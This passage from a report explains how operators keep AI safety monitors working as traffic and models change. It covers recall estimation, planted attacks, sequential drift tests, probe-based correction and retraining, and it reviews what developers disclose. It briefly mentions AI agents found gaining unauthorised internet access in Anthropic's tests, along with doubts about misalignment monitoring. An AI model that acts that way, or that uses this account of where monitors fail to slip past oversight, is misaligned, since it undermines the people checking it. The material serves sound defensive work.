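| 50 | 50,000 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% to 92% |

The same 10,000 labels include about 9,990 harmless items, enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points.

### Looking where bad items are likely

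An operator can find more bad items per label by sampling according to the monitor's score. In the earlier table of error counts, drift had cut recall to 30%. Suppose 50 of the 70 missed items scored just below the threshold, and the operator labels every flagged item, half of the items just below the threshold and about 1% of the rest.

| Group | Items | Bad items | Labels | Weight of each label | Bad items expected in the sample |
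|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,030 | 30 | 1,030 | 1 | 30 |
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 2 | 25 |
| All others | 97,070 | 20 | 1,000 | 97 | 0.2 |

Labelling these 3,030 items finds about 55 bad ones, whereas labelling the same number at random would find about three. Flagged items are overrepresented in the sample, so the raw recall of 30/55, or 55%, is far too high. Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each labelled item by the number of items it represents.

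The weights make the estimated number of bad items right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. About 81% of the time, the sample from the last group contains no bad item, and the estimated recall is 30/80, or 38%. About 17% of the time it contains one, which counts as 97, and the estimated recall drops to 17%.

Sampling by score is least useful when the monitor is confidently wrong. If only five of the 70 missed items were near the threshold and the operator labelled no lower-scoring items, they would estimate recall at 30/35, or 86%. A second monitor that makes different errors is then a better guide to which items to label.

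The operator can also plant known attacks in live traffic and count how many the monitor flags. Nobody has to label any traffic. If the monitor flags 60 out of 200, recall on these attacks is 30%, with an interval of 24% to 37%. Planted attacks pass through the whole live system, so they can also expose faults such as the empty replies that Leong's software turned into scores.

The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. Attacks from the monitor's own training data will make recall look too high, while attacks from testers who keep trying until something gets through will make it look too low. Weighting the results by how common each kind of attack is in real traffic can correct for the wrong mix, but not for kinds of attack that nobody planted. If the monitor catches 90% of one kind and 20% of another, and 80% of the planted attacks are of the first kind, the raw recall is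 76%. If the two kinds are equally common in real traffic, the weighted recall is 55%.

To find rare events in a very large collection, a developer can run a first scan that takes little compute and review only what it picks out. Anthropic did this in its wider scan for cases of unauthorised access, where the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The company's first search had missed a case because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked some of them.

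The four known incidents served as planted cases for the wider scan, which found all of them. This is limited evidence of high recall, because a scan that catches half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a scan that could find one was likely to find the others.

### Testing an error rate as labels arrive

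Labels often arrive in batches, and an operator will want to check the error rate after each one. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for this, because every check is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that stays valid however often the operator checks.

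The test assumes at first that the current error rate is at most the old error rate plus a tolerance ε, which the operator chooses. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

U is an upper confidence bound on the old error rate, computed once from old labelled data. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the current error rate, recomputed after each new label. If both bounds are correct and the error rate hasn't risen by more than ε, L_t can't exceed U + ε, so a false alarm can happen only when one of the bounds is wrong. To keep the chance of ever having a false alarm at or below 5%, the operator can allow a 2.5% chance that U is wrong and a 2.5% chance that L_t is ever wrong.

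Betting is one way to construct L_t, much as in a conformal martingale. Suppose the operator tracks the share of attacks the monitor misses, and U + ε is 20%. The capital starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 2.6 and each catch by 0.6. At a true miss rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40, and lower miss rates make this less likely. If it reaches 40, L_t is above 20% and the alarm goes off.

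If recall has fallen to 30%, the capital typically reaches 40 after seven or eight attacks. If recall has fallen only to 70%, this bet loses capital, and even the best bet for that case needs about 130 attacks. The test makes repeated checks safe, but finding 130 attacks still takes about 130,000 random labels if one item in a thousand is an attack.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they applied to the images, only shifting the digit's position consistently set off the alarm. An alarm based on the inputs could have gone off for all of them, including those that did little harm.

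The betting bound assumes a constant error rate. When the error rate keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas bound its average since the test began, but this average reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate is 5% for 10,000 labels and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 5,000 labels to reach 10%. The operator can instead start a new test with every label and act on the first alarm from any test. But if each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, this guarantees only an average of at least 1/δ labels before the first false alarm, or 20 labels when δ is 5%.

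The test remains valid when labels arrive late, since it uses only the labels it has, but the alarm is delayed. Selective labels are more dangerous. If reviewers label only flagged items, the test tracks the share of flags that are false and will never detect a miss. Sampling items by score and weighting them avoids this, but the test needs a known limit on how much one error can count. In the sampling example, that limit would rise from 1 to 97, and the test would need many more labels.

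### Matching the repair to the fault

Once an audit has shown that a monitor has become worse, the right repair depends on what changed.

| Fault | What labelled items show | Repair | Labels needed for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores moved together | AUC is unchanged, but recall and the false-positive rate are not | Move the threshold | Few or none |
| The signal points in a new direction | AUC has fallen, but refitting restores it | Refit the monitor or realign the activations | Both classes for refitting, none for realigning |
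| The signal has become weaker | AUC stays low after refitting | Use another layer, input or monitor | Both classes |
| The correct labels changed | Old and new labels disagree on the same items | Relabel and retrain | New labels for the affected items |

When bad items are rare, the operator can reset a threshold without labels by flagging the top 1% of recent traffic, because almost all recent traffic is harmless. But if attacks grow to 5% of traffic, flagging only the top 1% misses at least four-fifths of them, even if the monitor ranks every attack above every harmless item. Adaptive conformal inference also only moves a threshold, so it can't restore the ranking if the monitor no longer separates attacks from harmless items.

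After a model update, refitting a probe that screens prompts often takes little work, because the developer can reuse the old labelled prompts. A deception probe needs new labelled lies, because refitting it on honest examples alone can reverse its ranking, as happened in Jayabahu's game.

When the correct labels change, old examples can prevent the monitor from learning the new rules. Suppose the old training set has 5,000 school biology questions labelled harmful, and the developer adds 500 similar ones labelled harmless. A classifier that fits this data well will give such questions a 91% probability of being harmful. The developer has to relabel or remove the old examples. Retraining the monitor on its own verdicts, which worked for slowly changing jailbreaks, would only teach it the old rules again.

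Retraining with more weight on old examples that resemble new traffic can help with an input shift, but Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that its guarantees become empty if the new traffic contains inputs that the old data didn't cover.

### Correcting a classifier from its own activations

Sandoval and Topcu presented Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), which combines an alarm, an audit and several kinds of repair, in August 2026. RCV adds two linear probes to an existing text classifier. The probes read the classifier's activations, not the monitored model's, and estimate the probability that the classifier's verdict is correct under the company's written rules. If the estimate is below 50%, RCV reverses the verdict.

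One probe handles "safe" verdicts, which are wrong only when the classifier misses something harmful, and the other handles "unsafe" verdicts, which are wrong only when it blocks something harmless. Suppose that at a certain probe score, 90% of safe verdicts and 60% of unsafe ones are correct, and 80% of the verdicts at that score are safe. A single estimate for both kinds would be 84%, which is 24 points too high for the unsafe verdicts. Two probes did better than one in all 60 experimental comparisons.

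Across three classifiers and two datasets, RCV caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed. For Llama Guard 3 on the WildGuardMix dataset, it caught 35%, but only 10% when the probes were given just the classifier's score. The classifier had confidently scored many of these items as safe, so its score was little help in finding the errors, but its activations still contained useful information. A company therefore needs access to the classifier's activations to get most of the benefit.

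GPT-5-Nano, a language model, supplied the labels for fitting and testing the probes. On WildGuardMix, it agreed with the dataset's human labels on 93% of items. Sandoval and Topcu also scored the results against the human labels. By that measure, RCV slightly lowered Llama Guard 3's accuracy on WildGuardMix, from 95.0% to 94.6%, and lowered another classifier's from 98.7% to 95.7%. It raised accuracy in the other four combinations. Some of the disagreement between GPT-5-Nano and the human labels is intended, because GPT-5-Nano's rules also forbid agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. But RCV may also have learned some of GPT-5-Nano's mistakes.

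### A hundred simulated drift episodes

To detect drift, RCV counts how often the probes estimate that a verdict has less than a 50% chance of being correct, and how often they estimate less than 95%. It keeps both counts separately for safe and unsafe verdicts and runs a CUSUM alarm on each of the four counts.

In the simulated campaigns described earlier, which used Llama Guard 3 and WildGuardMix traffic, this alarm detected attacks in all ten harm categories in every run, when attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 attack items would have arrived. The medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, so the experiment doesn't show that RCV could detect attacks that make up 0.1% of traffic.

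In a separate experiment, each alarm triggered an audit. The researchers refitted the probes on 300 labelled items from the traffic mix at the time of the alarm, then tested them on another 300. They accepted the update if recall was no more than 5 percentage points below its pre-drift level and the false-positive rate was no more than 5 points above its pre-drift level. If the update failed, they added another 300 labels and tried again, up to four times in total.

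This repaired 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, and used a median of 600 labels per episode. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, 87 episodes passed. The other 13 still failed with 1,817 to 3,720 labels.

The accepted update had higher recall than the old probes in only 44 of the 79 episodes counted as repaired. Recall was the same in 27 and lower in eight. In those 35 episodes, the old probes must already have met the recall standard, because the update met it with equal or lower recall. The median gain across all 79 was 1.4 points, smaller than the standard error of 3 to 7 points for recall measured on 300 labels.

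The last resort is to fine-tune the classifier. The researchers tried this on one episode that had failed every audit. Fine-tuning on 480 labelled items raised the classifier's recall from 76.3% to 82.5%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 4.7% to 7.5%. Adding refitted probes brought recall to 79.1% and the false-positive rate to 3.1%, which met the standard.

The fine-tuning may have been unnecessary, because the original classifier failed the standard on a small test set but passed on a larger one without RCV. On 300 items, 47 of them unsafe, its recall was 72% (interval 58% to 83%). On 2,820 other items, 573 of them unsafe, its recall was 76% (interval 73% to 80%).

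Even the smaller set had far more unsafe items than an ordinary audit would. If one item in a thousand is unsafe, 300 random labels have only a 26% chance of including any unsafe item, and finding 47 would take about 47,000 labels. The budgets in this experiment therefore apply to large waves of attacks, not to rare attacks.

Repeated repairs can also make the alarm less sensitive. After each successful repair, RCV adds the new attacks to the reference traffic it treats as normal. In five runs with successive campaigns, the system completed up to four repairs before failing. Three runs ended when it couldn't complete a repair within the budget, and two when a campaign set off no alarm. In one of those two, attack items made up 54% of the reference traffic. Adapting to one change made a later one harder to detect, as with the adaptive forests that recovered before their alarms went off.

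### Choosing examples for retraining

A drift alarm that compares all the text at once can miss a change in a small but important part of it. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on toxic comments, using a small language model as the classifier. The model was trained on comments from before 2017 in the Civil Comments collection and tested on comments from 2017.

A general measure of change in the text was 0.078, far below its alarm level of 0.30, and the classifier's average uncertainty and average toxicity score hardly changed. But the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.2 points.

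All the measures that raised an alarm in this test used human annotations. Those that an operator could compute from the text or the classifier's scores stayed below their alarm levels. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models in place of these annotations, but they did not test how well these substitutes work.

They also took a classifier trained on one collection of comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The general measure again stayed just below its alarm level, at 0.28. This time the classifier's uncertainty rose enough to set off an alarm, so an operator would have noticed even without labels.

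Xin and colleagues then retrained each classifier on 800 labelled comments. For the targeted version, they chose mostly toxic comments with low scores and harmless ones with high scores, along with some uncertain cases. For the random version, they chose equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments at random.

| Test set and update | Recall | Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Accuracy |
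|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, no update | 84.5% | 7.7% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments, random | 85.0% | 5.0% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments, targeted | 87.8% | 6.1% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate, no update | 71.1% | 15.9% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate, random | 81.7% | 7.9% | 58.6% |
| DynaHate, targeted | 85.2% | 8.1% | 60.1% |

Targeted retraining had the highest reported recall on both sets, but the figures for random retraining are inconsistent. The percentage of all comments that are toxic and missed should equal the miss rate times the percentage that are toxic. On Civil Comments, the other two rows imply that half the comments are toxic. A recall of 85.0% would then put missed toxic comments at 7.5% of the total, but the reported figure is 5.0%. If the 5.0% is correct, recall was 90%, higher than with targeted retraining. The DynaHate figures have the same discrepancy, so it's unclear from this study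 which way of choosing examples is better.

The gain over no update may also come partly from the threshold. Xin and colleagues set the retrained classifiers' thresholds on comments from the new collection, aiming for a recall of 85%, but kept the old classifier's threshold from the old data. On DynaHate, targeted retraining raised recall to almost exactly 85%, but the false-positive rate, calculated from the published figures, also rose from about 63% to 71%. Changing the old classifier's threshold might have achieved much of this without retraining, but the study didn't test that. On Civil Comments, recall rose without more false alarms, so a new threshold alone is a less likely explanation there.

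### What developers disclose about maintenance

AI companies have published much more about how well their monitors work than about how they maintain them. In one published example, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August. No large developer appears to have published how soon it retests its monitors after a model update, how many labelled examples it uses, or what drop in recall would make it refit the monitors.

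An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, including automated checks of past activity, evaluations of those checks, and classifiers that can block actions. The report lists as one limit of its overall argument that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. If they did, tests of a monitor on the previous model would be a poor guide to how well it works on the next.

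In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's argument about misaligned models (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

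The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so it did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. The reviewers' doubts concern misalignment in general rather than drift. But if the risk is low mainly because the models can't do much harm, the company depends more on its monitors still working as the models become more capable.
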